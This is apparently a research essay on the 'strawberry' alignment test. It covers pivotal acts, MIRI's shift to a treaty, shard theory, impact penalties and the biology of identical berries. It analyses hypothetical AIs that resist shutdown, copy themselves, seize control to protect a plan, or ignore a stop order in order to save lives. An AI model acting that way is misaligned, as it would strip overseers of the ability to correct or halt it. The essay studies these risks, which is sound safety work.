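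Bensinger said he could imagine supporting this plan if he were confident that AGI was more than 200 years away, but he thought 8 or 25 years was more realistic. He agreed that AGI could speed up work on CEV, but said people would first need to align it well enough to trust its answers. A plausible argument about human values from an unaligned AI didn't reassure him. He added that anyone optimistic about finishing CEV quickly should be even more optimistic about strawberry alignment, which he thought was much easier.

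This last reply works only if strawberry alignment would be useful once people had it, and Porter doubted that. He expected that the world would be highly unstable if a handful of people used AGI to hold everyone else back, even if those people were the UN Security Council. Destroying GPUs wouldn't work forever, because people can compute in other ways. The group in charge would also be tempted to use its AGI for purposes unrelated to safety, and the group would become a kind of world government. CEV was supposed to settle what such a government should do, but Bensinger's plan would put the government in place before CEV.

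Bensinger shared Porter's pessimism about any group inclined to give in to such temptations. But he pointed out that an AI carrying out CEV would also take control of the world's future, and would leave less time for anyone to discuss the direction. Under his own plan, the operators could consult the rest of the world about whether CEV was a good idea and which version to use. Bensinger suggested that they really disagreed about how hard CEV is. Porter replied that he also disagreed about whether anybody could safely stop the world in the meantime.

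### Kosoy's case that preferences are easier to learn

Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on alignment, questions whether the bounded task is any easier. In the instruction "Put a strawberry on a plate without undesirable side effects," the word "undesirable" hides a great deal of complexity. In comments on Soares's 2022 post about the strawberry problem, she called corrigibility ill-defined even as an informal idea. An agent's utility function seems to her a much more natural concept, and it probably has a fairly short mathematical description. She would therefore have an AI learn its user's preferences directly.

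An AI that learned from its user's approval might deceive or replace the user to get more of it. Kosoy tries to prevent this by having the AI look only at the past. In her proposal, the AI treats the physical world as running many programs, some of which behave like agents with approximate utility functions. It identifies the user as one of the agents that existed before anyone switched the AI on, and works out what that agent wanted then, which nothing the AI does to the user afterwards can change. Kosoy admits that it is hard to define which programs the world is running and which of them are agents, though she has developed mathematical tools for doing so.

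Yudkowsky replied that if humans had a utility function and we knew it, nobody would need CEV. In practice, an AI would have to infer what people want in situations far outside their experience, using data that its developers gathered while it was still weak enough to be safe. He thinks this is much harder than training an AI to be corrigible. Kosoy answered that studying the program behind a person's behaviour reveals more about what they would want in unfamiliar situations than studying their individual actions does.

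Bensinger conceded that a bounded task might be the harder problem. He still preferred it, mainly because he didn't believe anyone could have CEV running within a few months or years of learning how to build AGI. Kosoy hoped to avoid that time pressure by doing most of the work beforehand, using simplified models of AGI.

Bensinger also thought that getting CEV 95% right could cause far more suffering than getting a strawberry AI 95% right. Kosoy gave the example of an AI that learns people don't want to die and preserves them forever without any sensation. She thought such outcomes unlikely but agreed that even a small chance was terrifying.

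Another participant pointed out that much depends on what "95% right" means. Suppose an AI is choosing between 100 possible futures, the best of which is worth 100 points. If each of its estimates is within 5% of the truth, the future it picks will be worth at least 90 points. But if 95 of the estimates are perfect and the other five are far too high, a maximiser will pick one of those five, which may be worth nothing. A bounded AI could make the same mistake, but it would do less damage as long as its limits held. If the 5% error was in the limits, the bounded AI could be just as dangerous as the maximiser.

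### Who would get to stop everyone else

Porter described Bensinger's aim as designing an AI that could take over the world without killing anyone. Bensinger thought the phrase "take over the world" was misleading. Past conquerors fought over scarce land and wealth, and humanity would have survived if none of them had tried. In his scenario, everyone dies unless somebody acts, and the universe has enough resources for the survivors to share. He admitted that AGI would bring serious risks and moral hazards whether a company, a government or an international body controlled it. But his defence assumes that whoever has the power will share the benefits as planned.

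Andrew Critch, another AI safety researcher, objects to what happens long before then. In *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* (2022), he accepts that a careless AGI project could cause human extinction, but he doesn't think an AI company should plan to shut the others down by force. Rival companies would fear sabotage and race to get AGI first. The company would also have to hire people willing to attack others' property, and they might eventually turn on it. Critch argues that a company could instead show neutral outsiders what its AI can do and get their help with regulation. He would like humanity to have ways of destroying dangerous computers in an emergency, but he doesn't want AI companies to plan this.

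Critch's *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (2022) proposes that many states and companies bring about the change in stages. They might make the internet much more secure and install devices that disable any computer running a rogue AI. Yudkowsky sarcastically asked what the world dictatorship operating these devices would do to countries that refused to let it monitor their computers. He said he talked about burning GPUs to be frank about how frightening such plans are, and he thought Critch's plan sounded gentler because it was vaguer.

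Critch concedes that coordinating so many institutions may fail. Someone who replied to his first post described a trade-off between technical and political ability. A person who could build a perfectly aligned superintelligence in a basement would need no political support, and a leader with unlimited political power would need no AI. Any realistic plan needs some of both, and a plan with less of one needs more of the other. MIRI originally relied mostly on technical ability.

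### From a pivotal act to a treaty

By early 2024 MIRI had put its main effort into politics. In its mission and strategy update, MIRI (2024) explained that it used to have much more hope in using aligned AI to prevent the spread of AGI, because an international ban had looked so difficult. Since then it had become even more pessimistic about solving alignment in time, and the public and politicians had taken its warnings more seriously than it expected. It still thought political efforts were very unlikely to succeed, but every other plan it knew of looked worse. By mid-2024, according to MIRI's newsletter, Bensinger was proposing that the United States lead an international alliance to halt progress towards superintelligence.

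The call for a halt has since become more detailed. In *The Problem*, Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) expect human extinction if superintelligence is built with anything like current methods, but say that sufficiently aggressive policy could prevent it. In November 2025, MIRI's governance researchers drafted a treaty that would stop dangerous advances while letting people keep using today's safe AI (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*). In June 2026, MIRI reported in *Announcing: AI StopWatch* that it had published an article in The Hill urging the US government to coordinate a global halt.

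The new strategy keeps much of Bensinger's 2022 argument. People still have to stop anyone from building a dangerous AGI before they can take their time over human values, but governments would now stop it by treaty, without using an AGI. His later essay *An artificially structured argument for expecting AGI ruin* already allowed for this by calling for a pivotal act or some other way to pause AGI development. If a treaty held, nobody would have to solve strawberry alignment in a hurry.

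A treaty also answers part of Critch's objection, because no company would be secretly planning to disable its rivals. But Yudkowsky's questions to Critch about monitoring and about countries that refuse now apply to MIRI's own proposal. The draft relies on legal prohibitions and several kinds of verification. In the July 2026 version, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026) judge that these would be enough if governments adopted them today, but that advances in AI could make them less effective. They also say the political will doesn't yet exist. MIRI's updates page mentions later calls for a possible slowdown from the heads of AI companies and more than a thousand employees.

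Even after a lasting halt, researchers might not return directly to the strawberry task. According to the 2024 update, Yudkowsky and Soares think people shouldn't attempt technical alignment at their present level of intelligence. They would rather enhance human intelligence first, for example by running human minds on computers, and leave alignment to those smarter people. Others at MIRI were more hopeful about technical research, and MIRI researcher Lisa Thiergart wanted such research to remain a substantial part of the institute's work.

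## The case that it is the wrong test

Alex Turner doubts the first step in Bensinger's argument for strawberries, that the task is a fair stand-in for what people would need from an AGI. Turner had spent years designing impact penalties, so he was not opposed to low-impact AI. But in June 2022, in the comments under Soares's post, he called the strawberry problem unnatural and perhaps misleading, since "there's no guarantee there's even a reasonable solution". He meant that it might be much harder than getting an AI to carry out a pivotal act, so people could fail at it and still have what they needed.

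### Dogs, diamonds and strawberries

Yudkowsky thinks the choice of goal adds little to the difficulty of directing an AI at all. Turner thinks some goals are far harder to instil than others. By his estimate, an AI that makes lots of diamonds would be only a little harder to build than one that makes lots of dogs. An AI that makes as many diamonds as possible would be harder still, and the strawberry AI would be far harder to build than the one that makes dogs.

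He admitted that he hadn't explained this ranking, but he gave a reason for starting with dogs. Many people care about dogs, so at least one learning process produces intelligent minds that do, whereas no known mind wants only two matching strawberries.

The human example doesn't tell developers how to get the same result in a machine. People who love dogs have human brains and have usually spent time with dogs, and it's unclear how much of this an AI would need. An AI that loved dogs might also be a disaster for everyone else, because it might want the land under cities for kennels. Building one would show that developers can direct an AI, but the goal doesn't include a point at which the AI should stop.

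Soares accepts part of the ranking. He agrees that it is easier to get an AI to turn as much of the universe as possible into diamonds than to get two strawberries and nothing else, because the diamond goal doesn't require corrigibility and "diamond" is a simpler concept than "strawberry" or "cellularly identical". But he says that knowing some directions are easy doesn't help developers find out which direction an AI is pointing in once it has become generally capable, and they would have to find that out for dogs as well.

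Later in 2022, Turner described how developers might train an AI to make diamonds, in *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem*. He wasn't confident that events would go as he described, but he expected the general approach to work for some sensible design choices. In December he added that he wasn't trying to get a diamond maximiser. He thought it "extremely hard and anti-natural" to get an agent that thinks over its values and settles on optimising a single quantity. Soares replied that Turner's training wouldn't produce an AGI, only an unintelligent robot that steers towards diamonds.

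### A mind with many motives

Turner's objections rest on *shard theory*, which he and Quintin Pope developed in 2022 to explain how minds come to want things. According to the theory, learning builds up many separate influences on behaviour, called shards, and each becomes active in situations like the ones that formed it. To predict what a man will do when he visits his mother, Turner would ask how the last visit felt, whether the man is shy, and whether he'll be tired, rather than work out the best action for some fixed life goal.

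He illustrates how a shard grows with an AI learning to solve mazes. At first it picks up a crude habit, such as heading for the red exit whenever the exit is near. With more training, the habit turns into planning. When the exit is close in a straight line, the AI searches every route up to four moves ahead, and if that fails, it goes back to taking whichever step looks best. It now reliably brings about a particular result, although nobody gave it a utility function.

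Training an AI to invent new biotechnology would presumably reward it for many things, such as running careful experiments, obtaining equipment and working with people. On Turner's account, each of these could give the AI a lasting motive. He doubts that anyone could raise a child to value copying a strawberry above everything else and to have few other values, even with a deep understanding of human motivation. The comparison is suggestive, but children are born with hunger, fear and a need for company, whereas an AI's developers choose what to reward, so they might be able to produce a mind with fewer motives than any person has.

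Turner and his colleagues later looked for shards in a small neural network that moves a mouse through mazes towards cheese. As they expected, they found several goals that depended on the situation. In some positions the mouse seemed drawn to both the cheese and the right-hand side of the maze. When they subtracted a particular pattern from the network's internal activity, the mouse ignored the cheese and went right. Changing a single number inside the network was often enough to send the mouse to a spot they chose.

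This is decent evidence that a trained network can have more than one goal, though a maze-solver is very far from an AGI. It is also evidence for one of Yudkowsky's worries, since nobody wanted the mouse to look for the right-hand side of the maze.

The theory is weakest on what happens as a mind becomes more intelligent. One reviewer complained that its supporters were so keen to refute the picture of a rational maximiser that they ignored how rational agents might emerge from shards. Turner replied that he had written a little about this but had burned out before getting past the basics. He does think many minds made of shards would eventually maximise some utility function built from their existing motives. In that case, an AI could again favour the guarded plan. It might still prefer the short plan if its final utility function gave some weight to its operators' wishes, but it would not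 if it had lost those motives along the way.

In 2024 he still thought shard theory was broadly correct. He wished he had called it a "frame" instead of a theory, and he found it harder to apply to chatbots than to an AI in a maze.

### Stopping on a dime

Turner finds the requirement to "do nothing else" even more troubling than the strawberry task itself. He struggles to see how anyone could train a sophisticated mind and then have it "stop on a dime" after one task. He thinks the same problem would arise with an easier goal, such as breeding one new puppy. The AI would repeat the reasoning that led to the first puppy and find a way to get a second. It would also realise that it had to keep existing to do this, which would give it a reason to protect itself.

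A maximiser blocks shutdown to make its two strawberries slightly more certain, whereas Turner's AI would block it to get a third strawberry. A penalty slightly above 0.0099 would make the maximiser choose the short plan, but it might not deter an AI that wanted many more strawberries.

Turner titled a December 2022 post, listed on LessWrong's *Shard Theory* page, "Positive values seem more robust and lasting than prohibitions". "Do nothing else" is a prohibition, and his account of motives suggests why it might not last. An AI that likes making strawberries will seek out chances to make more, and each success can strengthen the motive. A reluctance to do anything else comes into play only when the AI is considering something else, and the AI may not recognise that a new case counts. For example, an AI that had learned not to disable its off switch might not notice that renting a second computer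 has much the same effect.

Yudkowsky could agree with nearly all of this, because it is an argument that stopping is hard. He and Turner differ on whether anyone needs an AI that stops so completely. Turner doesn't think an AI's mixture of motives has to be perfect. In his view, the more strongly it cares about people, the more their welfare will count in its decisions. He describes the work as "a game of inches". An AI that mostly cares about the right things gets no credit on the strawberry test.

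### An AI that cares too much to stop

Turner suspects that if developers succeeded in building an AI that cares about people, it would fail the test when they asked it for two strawberries and nothing else. About 155,000 people die every day, and in his view the world is meanwhile getting closer to destruction by some other AI. An AI that can invent the biotechnology for the strawberries could probably save many of those people. To pass the test, it would have to let them die, and apparently it would also have to be indifferent to its own survival.

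If Turner is right, developers could succeed at alignment without solving the strawberry problem, which is one reason he suspects it may be the harder of the two.

But an AI can care about people and still wait. A surgeon visiting an unfamiliar hospital doesn't walk into the operating theatre and pick up a scalpel, even if she is better than anyone on the staff. She knows that the staff can't tell her from an impostor, and that a hospital where visitors did this would be dangerous. An AI that understood why its operators were testing it might stop for a similar reason. But about a million people die each week, and a caring AI might decide that the harm from waiting was too great, so caring about people doesn't determine what it would do.

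When an AI ignores an instruction to stop and says it wants to save lives, its operators can't easily tell whether it is telling the truth. Anyone following Bensinger's plan would want an AI that stops even if it sincerely wants to save lives, and would count the refusal as a failure. Turner's argument weighs against the claim that every safe AI would pass the test, but it is a much weaker reason not to want an AI that passes.

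### Coffee in a stranger's kitchen

Another critic in the same discussion found "the whole strawberry thing" confusing because it didn't correspond to any problem people care about. The critic also found the wording vague and proposed replacing the task with the Wozniak test, named after Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, in which a simple robot enters a home it has never seen and makes coffee with whatever it finds there. Anyone could check whether the robot had affected anything outside the house. The critic argued that if alignment is as hard as Yudkowsky believes, getting a robot to do this consistently should be just as difficult.

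A defender of the strawberry problem replied that this would be a much easier test, because the robot could be far less intelligent and people could easily supervise it.

The reply is right about the simple robot. Yudkowsky's argument is about AIs that can find plans their operators would never think of, and a robot that struggles to find the kettle is not that capable. If it breaks a cup, the reason is probably clumsiness. Turner made a similar point in 2024, looking back on his own research into robots that break vases while cleaning. He found it hard to imagine a robot based on a language model understanding that someone wanted a clean room and then smashing the vases because it took the request too literally. Such a robot might well smash them by misjudging how its arm would move.

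The coffee test would be much more interesting if the robot were a superintelligent maximiser. If told to make the coffee, it would protect its plan by copying itself and keeping people out of the kitchen. Directing it and getting it to stop would be about as hard as in the strawberry task, with the advantage that everyone knows what a cup of coffee is. But it could pass by following an ordinary recipe, without using any of the abilities that make it dangerous, whereas the strawberry task requires them.

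### Wanting strawberries and being asked for them

Turner's remarks about unnatural goals apply to an AI that wants two strawberries for their own sake and wants nothing else. The wording of the problem doesn't require such an AI. A laboratory technician who doesn't care at all about two matching cell cultures can still spend a month growing them because someone asked her to and she wants to do her job well.

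Pope drew this distinction in 2023, in reply to Yudkowsky's interview on the Bankless podcast. In the interview, Yudkowsky described the task as copying a given strawberry so that the two look the same under an ordinary optical microscope, a clearer standard than he gave in 2018. Pope objected that nobody could raise a person whose values revolved around this one task. He thought that looking for a method that could produce such values was a terrible idea, because it would mean avoiding the only process known to produce values compatible with ours.

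Pope also denied that a good alignment technique should work equally well for every goal. How well developers can instil a behaviour depends roughly on how many examples of it they have. They have almost no examples of people duplicating strawberries, but many of people following instructions, doing research and acting on ordinary human values. Pope would therefore train an AI on these broader aims, including not disrupting things, and then have it work on the strawberries in many steps under human supervision. He pointed out that the best AI poets are general language models prompted to write a poem. He would rather nobody had a technique that worked for any goal, because it would also make it easy to build an AI obsessed with paperclips.

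Pope's proposal removes the problem of the unnatural goal. It leaves open whether the examples give the AI a motive or only the behaviour, which is what worries Soares. It also doesn't fully answer Turner's point about stopping, because the desire to carry out instructions could recur just as the desire for puppies does. An AI that liked completing tasks might finish the strawberries and then pester its operators for another job, or persuade them to keep giving it easy ones. An AI with ordinary human values would also have more reasons to intervene when people are dying than one that cared only about strawberries.

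Still, most people would settle for an AI that finished the strawberry task and asked what to do next. By 2024 Turner himself was wondering whether an AI agent would check with its user before doing anything drastic if simply asked to. How far current agents can be trusted to follow such requests is an empirical question.

### Whether passing is necessary or enough

A safe AI could fail the strawberry test by tidying up the laboratory after finishing the task, or by starting work on malaria with its operators' approval. An AI could also fail the test and still meet the low standard for survival that Yudkowsky sets in *AGI Ruin*. Passing the test is therefore not necessary for safety, at least if safety means that humanity survives.

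Passing the test would also not give people everything they want from alignment. A participant in another discussion of the problem noted that someone with a safe strawberry-copier might still not know how to combine different people's preferences, or how to apply human values in very strange situations. An AI that did exactly what it was told and then stopped would also obey a tyrant. *What is it to solve the alignment problem* deliberately uses a more demanding definition of success than copying a strawberry with a less than 50% chance of killing everyone, though it doesn't require confidence that the solution would work for an AI as intelligent as physics allows.

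Supporters can reply that they meant the task as a sign that developers can direct an AI, not as a complete definition of safety. *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* includes a summary of this position, in answer to people who think language models have made the problem much easier. In an old Yudkowsky story, a genie gets someone's mother out of a building by throwing her out. A language model would know this wasn't what the person wanted. According to the summary, MIRI's researchers answer that the hard part was always getting an AI to care, and that being able to point one "in whatever direction you choose" is about 99% of the problem.

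People don't need to be able to point an AI in "whatever direction you choose". Developers who could direct an AI towards any goal could direct it towards the strawberry task, but failing at that task would show only that they couldn't direct it towards every goal. They might still be able to direct it towards a good one. Turner and Pope are right about this, and it weakens the claim that the strawberry task contains nearly all of the alignment problem.

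Even with the critics' easier goals, developers would still need to know what an AI is aiming at. If they tried to give it a love of dogs or a habit of following instructions, they would have to be able to tell whether they had succeeded before it became too powerful to correct. Those who wanted to use it for a single pivotal act would also need it to leave the rest of the world alone, though they could tolerate minor side effects such as a tidied laboratory.

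## How much intelligence the strawberries would take

In MIRI's transcript, Yudkowsky told Harris that the strawberry task is "difficult enough to force the AI to invent new technology". An AI that capable could also carry out the guarded plan. But new technology doesn't always come from one brilliant inventor. If thousands of limited workers, human or artificial, could produce the strawberries by trial and error, nobody would need to switch on a dangerous AI.

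### What would have to match

Two strawberries identical at the cellular level would have the same number of cells, and each cell would match its counterpart in type, position and state. A cell's state includes whether it is still dividing, which of its genes are active and how much sugar it has stored. States can match only roughly, because an exact match would require the molecules to match too, which the task excludes.

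Cloning falls far short of this. The essayist Gwern points out in *What If Everyone Was A Clone?* that real clones are identical twins separated in time, not copies of the kind a computer makes. Two strawberries from cloned plants have the same genome in their flesh but not in their seeds. *A roadmap for research in octoploid strawberry* explains that the flesh is a modified stem tip, the receptacle. The true fruits are the achenes, the dry specks on the surface, each of which holds one seed. Each seed comes from its own egg cell and pollen grain, so different seeds usually inherit different selections of the parents' genes.

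The achenes also control how the flesh grows, by producing the hormone auxin. According to *Reporter gene expression reveals precise auxin synthesis sites*, auxin in the achenes starts to rise three days after fertilisation and peaks around day 12 at about 70 nanograms per gram, compared with about 5 in the flesh. Removing the achenes after pollination stops the flesh from developing, but adding auxin restores its growth. A berry that is poorly pollinated on one side tends to grow lopsided, whatever its genome.

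Growth then magnifies small accidents. Strawberry flesh grows at first mainly by cell division and later mainly by the expansion of existing cells, as *Molecular mechanisms of plant hormones and sugars regulates strawberry fruit development* describes. If a patch of flesh comes from one cell that doubles 20 times, it should have 1,048,576 cells. If a single cell dies after the tenth doubling, the patch ends up 1,024 cells short. If one of the first two cells dies, half the patch is missing. Neighbouring cells may grow to fill the gap and preserve the berry's shape, but the two berries would still not match cell for cell.

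### A thousand people for a hundred years

Before AI proved the Riemann hypothesis, two people argued online about whether the strawberry task requires deep insight. One of them, here called the planner, thought it required an enormous amount of fiddly work and sketched a way to do it.

The planner's team would first preserve the plate, because the wording asks for "this particular plate here" and the project might take centuries. Next they would need genetically identical fertilised ovules, the parts of a flower that become seeds. They could get these by crossing two parents that each carry only one version of every gene. They would cut the strawberry's genome down to the minimum needed to make a strawberry, and grow the fruit off the plant, perhaps in darkness and weightlessness, from cells that divide only in response to a trigger such as light. Then they would debug the process until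 two berries came out the same. The planner guessed that this would take a thousand people a hundred years.

The sceptic found this wild, arguing that people are extremely confused about how to make such strawberries and that the simplest method might involve nanotechnology. The sceptic thought anyone who managed it could probably mass-produce humans with matching cells without much more trouble. The planner expected most of the team's knowledge to apply only to the species they had chosen, or even to the one genome. This disagreement matters for safety because, if the planner is right, a laboratory that had mastered a single strawberry would have gained little power over anything else.

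The sceptic's best objection was that growth is chaotic. If the difference between two berries doubles with each round of cell division, it is 1,024 times as large after ten rounds, so starting with two nearly identical ovules helps very little. But if the team measured the berries after each round and removed nine-tenths of the difference, each round would multiply it by 2 × 0.1, or 0.2. After ten rounds, about a ten-millionth of the original difference would remain. New differences would keep appearing, but they would shrink too.

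Chaos rules out setting the conditions once and waiting, but it may not rule out making corrections as the fruit grows. The planner accepted this and suggested using light to release auxin at chosen points inside the fruit. The corrections would have to be finer than a single cell, to adjust each cell's size, shape and orientation. This would be very hard to engineer, because someone would have to see every cell in a growing berry and aim light through flesh that scatters it. The planner expected the details to be wrong and the team to find better ones as they went.

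### What plant scientists can already do

The planner was too pessimistic about one step. The planner knew that people had grown tomatoes off the plant, but expected repeating this with strawberries to be difficult and slow. A researcher named Nitsch had already done it in 1953, by cutting pollinated strawberry flowers from their plants and placing them in a solution of minerals and sugar. *Cultured fruit* (Van der Zee, Peeters and colleagues, 2025) recounts this history and cites a 1992 system for growing strawberries in a similar way. Fruits grown this way have all the normal anatomy but often stay small.

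The planner also started from the wrong part of the flower, the ovule. An ovule grows into a seed, but the flesh grows from the receptacle, so the team would need the whole flower. They could instead leave out the seeds and supply the auxin themselves. This would remove hundreds of things that have to match, but someone would have to decide whether a strawberry without seeds still counts.

Making the flower itself from a scrap of tissue is harder. *Integrating meristem initiation and floral fate control* calls flowering in tissue culture a critical bottleneck for breeding programmes. Van der Zee and colleagues report that researchers using hormone treatments have got flowers from tobacco tissue every time, but from tomato tissue at most half the time, and that only 1% of the tomato pieces formed a fruit. Niels Peeters, who works on this step, says a piece of stalk can carry on growing into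 a flower as if it remembered what it was doing. How it does so "is a mystery", he says in an interview quoted by HortiDaily. The sceptic could cite this as proof of how little anyone understands, though the planner could answer that Peeters can produce flowers without knowing how the process works.

Work on other plants supports the planner's guess that the lessons would be narrow. A team at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory made more than 70 mutant strains of tomato and *Arabidopsis*, a weed that biologists use as a standard test plant. They found that the two species can regulate the same gene in very different ways. A team that understood tomatoes might have to repeat much of the work for strawberries.

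None of these researchers was trying to make two fruits match cell for cell. The closest figures compare tomatoes grown in culture with tomatoes grown on the vine. The cultured fruit had only seven of 25 flavour compounds within 25% of the normal level, and about ten times as much of the red pigment lycopene. Two cultured tomatoes might resemble each other much more closely, since van der Zee and colleagues expect growers to control cultured fruit far more precisely than fruit on a plant, but fruits with similar flavour can still be very far from matching cell for cell.

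The planner suspected that Yudkowsky had imagined something more like *bioprinting*, in which a machine deposits living cells in a chosen arrangement. This would avoid chaotic growth, because the cells wouldn't need to divide. A machine that placed 1,000 cells a second could lay down a berry's ten million cells in under three hours. At one mistake per million, ten of them would be wrong. But bioprinters generally squeeze out gel containing many cells at once, without controlling where each one goes. Plant cells also have stiff walls, which bond to their neighbours as the tissue grows, so cells printed in the right places would still need to bond before they formed a strawberry.

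### Proofs, proteins and ripening fruit

The planner contrasted the strawberries with the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers whose proof seemed to need insight more than labour. In August 2026, Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* reported that neither humans nor AI had made any progress on it. That November, Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* reported that the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge had released a proof on the 20th that he had found with the company's AI, Claude.

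If the strawberry task needs insight after all, as the sceptic thought, AI is now much closer to having enough of it. But mathematics gives an AI unusually good feedback. Alpöge's proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026). After Claude disproved another famous conjecture that July, the mathematician Akhil Mathew told Fortune (2026) that one can check such a result, "but it would be nice to be able to tell a story". Mathematicians can be certain of a checked result without that explanation, but biologists who don't know why a recipe worked can't be sure that it will work on the next batch.

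They also have to wait for the fruit to grow. Fruit in culture develops no faster than fruit on the plant, and a strawberry takes about a month from flower to ripeness. A century therefore allows about 1,200 rounds of growing a berry and using the result to plan the next one. Running more cultures at once is fairly cheap. Commercial laboratories already clone 1.5 to 2 billion plantlets a year, according to van der Zee and colleagues, at $0.11 to $0.26 each, so a million would cost at most $260,000. Cultured berries would cost more because they are bigger and take longer. But a million berries grown in the same month are still only one round, so a cleverer designer would help mainly by needing fewer rounds.

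AI protein design still involves trial and error, but good guesses can keep the number of trials small. In *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that its general-purpose models could design new proteins, with specialised models helping to supply sequences and choose candidates. In laboratory tests, proteins based on the designs showed evidence of binding across five targets. About 11% of the designs bound their targets, according to UA.News in *OpenAI says 11% of protein designs bound to targets* (November 2026), which summarises a news report in Nature. If each design has an independent 11% chance of binding, a laboratory that tests 20 of them has about a 90% chance of finding at least one that binds.

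The planner's team could use such proteins, for example to build the light-sensitive switches that control cell division. But binding to a target is a single function, measured in a simple test. Steering millions of cells through weeks of growth is a different kind of problem, so success with proteins is only weak evidence that an AI could do it.

### Many limited workers or one designer

A thousand people working for a hundred years would do 100,000 person-years of work, or roughly five million person-weeks. Suppose AIs did this work in one-week pieces. METR, a group that tests AI systems, measures their ability by *time horizon*. Thomas Kwa, a main author of METR's study, defines this as the amount of serial human labour an AI can replace with a 50% success rate. An AI with a one-week horizon would need two attempts per piece on average, as long as somebody noticed the failures. If nobody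 did, a chain of ten pieces would come out right only once in 1,024 tries.

Ngo's safer AI, which does excellent experiments for a few days and then loses track of what it is doing, couldn't make the strawberries alone. Millions of short runs might succeed, with good notes and people checking the results. Each run would have a narrow job, such as finding the sugar concentration that gives the most even growth. An AI with that job would gain little from building a fortress, and may not know that its work is part of a project to put strawberries on a plate.

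The sceptic doubted that anyone could divide the work up this way, because good research depends on many high-level decisions, and people without a deep understanding of the subject would make them badly. The sceptic compared them to someone with no university mathematics suggesting strategies to Terence Tao, a leading mathematician. And if dividing up the work were easy, an AI could do that too, and the people would be unnecessary. The planner replied that people and AIs fail in different ways. An AI might get stuck without realising it, and a person could notice.

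The Riemann proof partly supports each of them. Alpöge guided the approach at first, but Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026) quotes him as saying that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". By that account, a person was useful for part of the work, but he was an expert, and by the end he was no longer keeping up.

If supervisors fell behind like that on the strawberries, they would be tempted to let one AI assign the jobs. That AI would know the whole goal and plan years ahead, so it could consider the guarded plan even if none of its workers could. The danger would then depend on who did the planning and hardly at all on how clever each worker was.

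Time pressure makes the temptation stronger. Yudkowsky allowed the first groups with AGI two years at best, which is enough time for only about 24 successive crops of strawberries. A project that takes a century might fulfil the task as worded, but nobody could carry out a pivotal act that slowly. A one-year deadline for the strawberries would rule out the planner's route and require an AI much closer to the one Yudkowsky had in mind.

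## Whether "no side effects" can be defined

An AI that could finish the strawberries within a year could also think of drastic plans that its designers had never thought to penalise. An *impact penalty*, a term that the designers subtract from the AI's utility, would cover these too, because it grows with how much the AI changes the world. Armstrong and Levinstein (2015), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, write the AI's utility as

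U = u − μR

where u is the utility of the task alone, R is a number for how much the AI changes the world, and μ sets how heavily that change counts. The hard part is R. Somebody has to turn "how much the AI changes the world" into a number, and a very capable AI will then look for plans that keep the number low, whether or not they keep the damage low.

### How large the penalty has to be

Suppose for now that somebody has found a good R, which is 0 for doing nothing, 1 for the short plan and 100 for the guarded plan. With μ at 0.01, the short plan is worth 0.99 − 0.01, or 0.98. The guarded plan is worth 0.9999 − 1, which is slightly below zero, so a maximiser chooses the short plan.

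Many other values of μ would also work. The short plan beats the guarded plan when 0.99 − μ is more than 0.9999 − 100μ, or when μ is more than 0.0001. It beats doing nothing when μ is less than 0.99. The designers could therefore misjudge μ by a factor of thousands and the AI would still choose the short plan.

The range is this wide because the guarded plan scores so much more than the short one. If the short plan scores a and the guarded plan scores b, then μ has to satisfy

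0.0099 / (b − a) < μ < 0.99 / a

and some μ does so only if b is more than 1.01 times a. A gap of just over 1% sounds easy to achieve. But if R is the same for every plan, the penalty takes the same amount from each, and the AI chooses the guarded plan whatever μ is. If every plan except doing nothing scores 100, the AI follows the guarded plan for any μ below about 0.01 and does nothing for any μ above it. It never follows the short plan.

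In practice nobody would know the scores in advance. Armstrong and Levinstein consider starting with a μ so large that the AI does nothing, then lowering it until the AI does something useful. They don't think this is especially safe. The designers might lower μ a million times without any effect and then skip the safe range. There might also be no safe range, since the news that an AI had done anything at all could influence later AI research, economic policy and even philosophy.

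### A world in which nobody switched the AI on

Measuring an AI's impact requires a *baseline*, a state of the world to compare against. Armstrong and Levinstein choose the world in which the AI never switched on. To make this a real possibility, they imagine sending the switch-on signal through an unstable gas that has a tiny chance of blocking it. If X is the event that the signal gets through, the AI can compare what it expects of the world given X with what it would expect given not-X. They would also keep the AI in a sealed box, so that people outside can't tell whether it is running and won't change their behaviour because of it.

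Armstrong and Levinstein compare the two worlds using ordinary facts, such as the air pressure in Dhaka, the brightness of the night at the South Pole, the rotation speed of Jupiter's moon Io and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. Comparing them atom by atom wouldn't work, because any action rearranges atoms. They want millions of these variables, if not billions, and call the method "twenty billion questions". The variables don't need to matter in themselves. They hope that an AI couldn't take over the world without disturbing many of them at once. The list can't include the AI's own electricity consumption, which changes as soon as the AI is on, but it can include the whole county's.

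Let V be one possible setting of all the variables together. One of their suggestions for R is the largest gap between the probabilities of any setting with and without the AI:

R = max |P(V given X) − P(V given not-X)|

A small example shows a weakness in this version. Suppose there are only 40 variables, each as unpredictable as a coin toss, so every setting has a probability of just under one in a trillion. If an AI fixes the values of five variables, the settings that remain possible become 32 times as likely. That is still less than 30 in a trillion, so R barely changes even though the AI controls an eighth of the variables. Adding up the gaps over all settings and halving the total works much better, giving 0.97 on a scale from 0 to 1. But an AI that fixed all 40 variables would score almost exactly 1, so this measure barely distinguishes a limited disturbance from total control. Armstrong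 and Levinstein say that softer versions of their formula could also work, but they don't settle on one.

They also suggest judging impact by how hard it is to detect. Someone who lived in nineteenth-century London and left no trace presumably had very little impact. The AI's penalty could depend on how much evidence an ideal observer fifty years from now would need to work out that the AI had been on.

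### Ways the penalty fails

A penalty may stop working when the AI learns more physics. Suppose the penalty R counts the things that the AI affects. At first, the AI has a crude model of the world, so it counts only a bench, some machines and a plate for making strawberries, but the whole street for building a fortress. It then learns that every transistor it switches moves electrons, which very faintly influence everything in its future. Every plan now gets the same penalty, and the AI follows the plan with the fortress. Its designers would have had no warning, because the AI behaved well in every earlier test.

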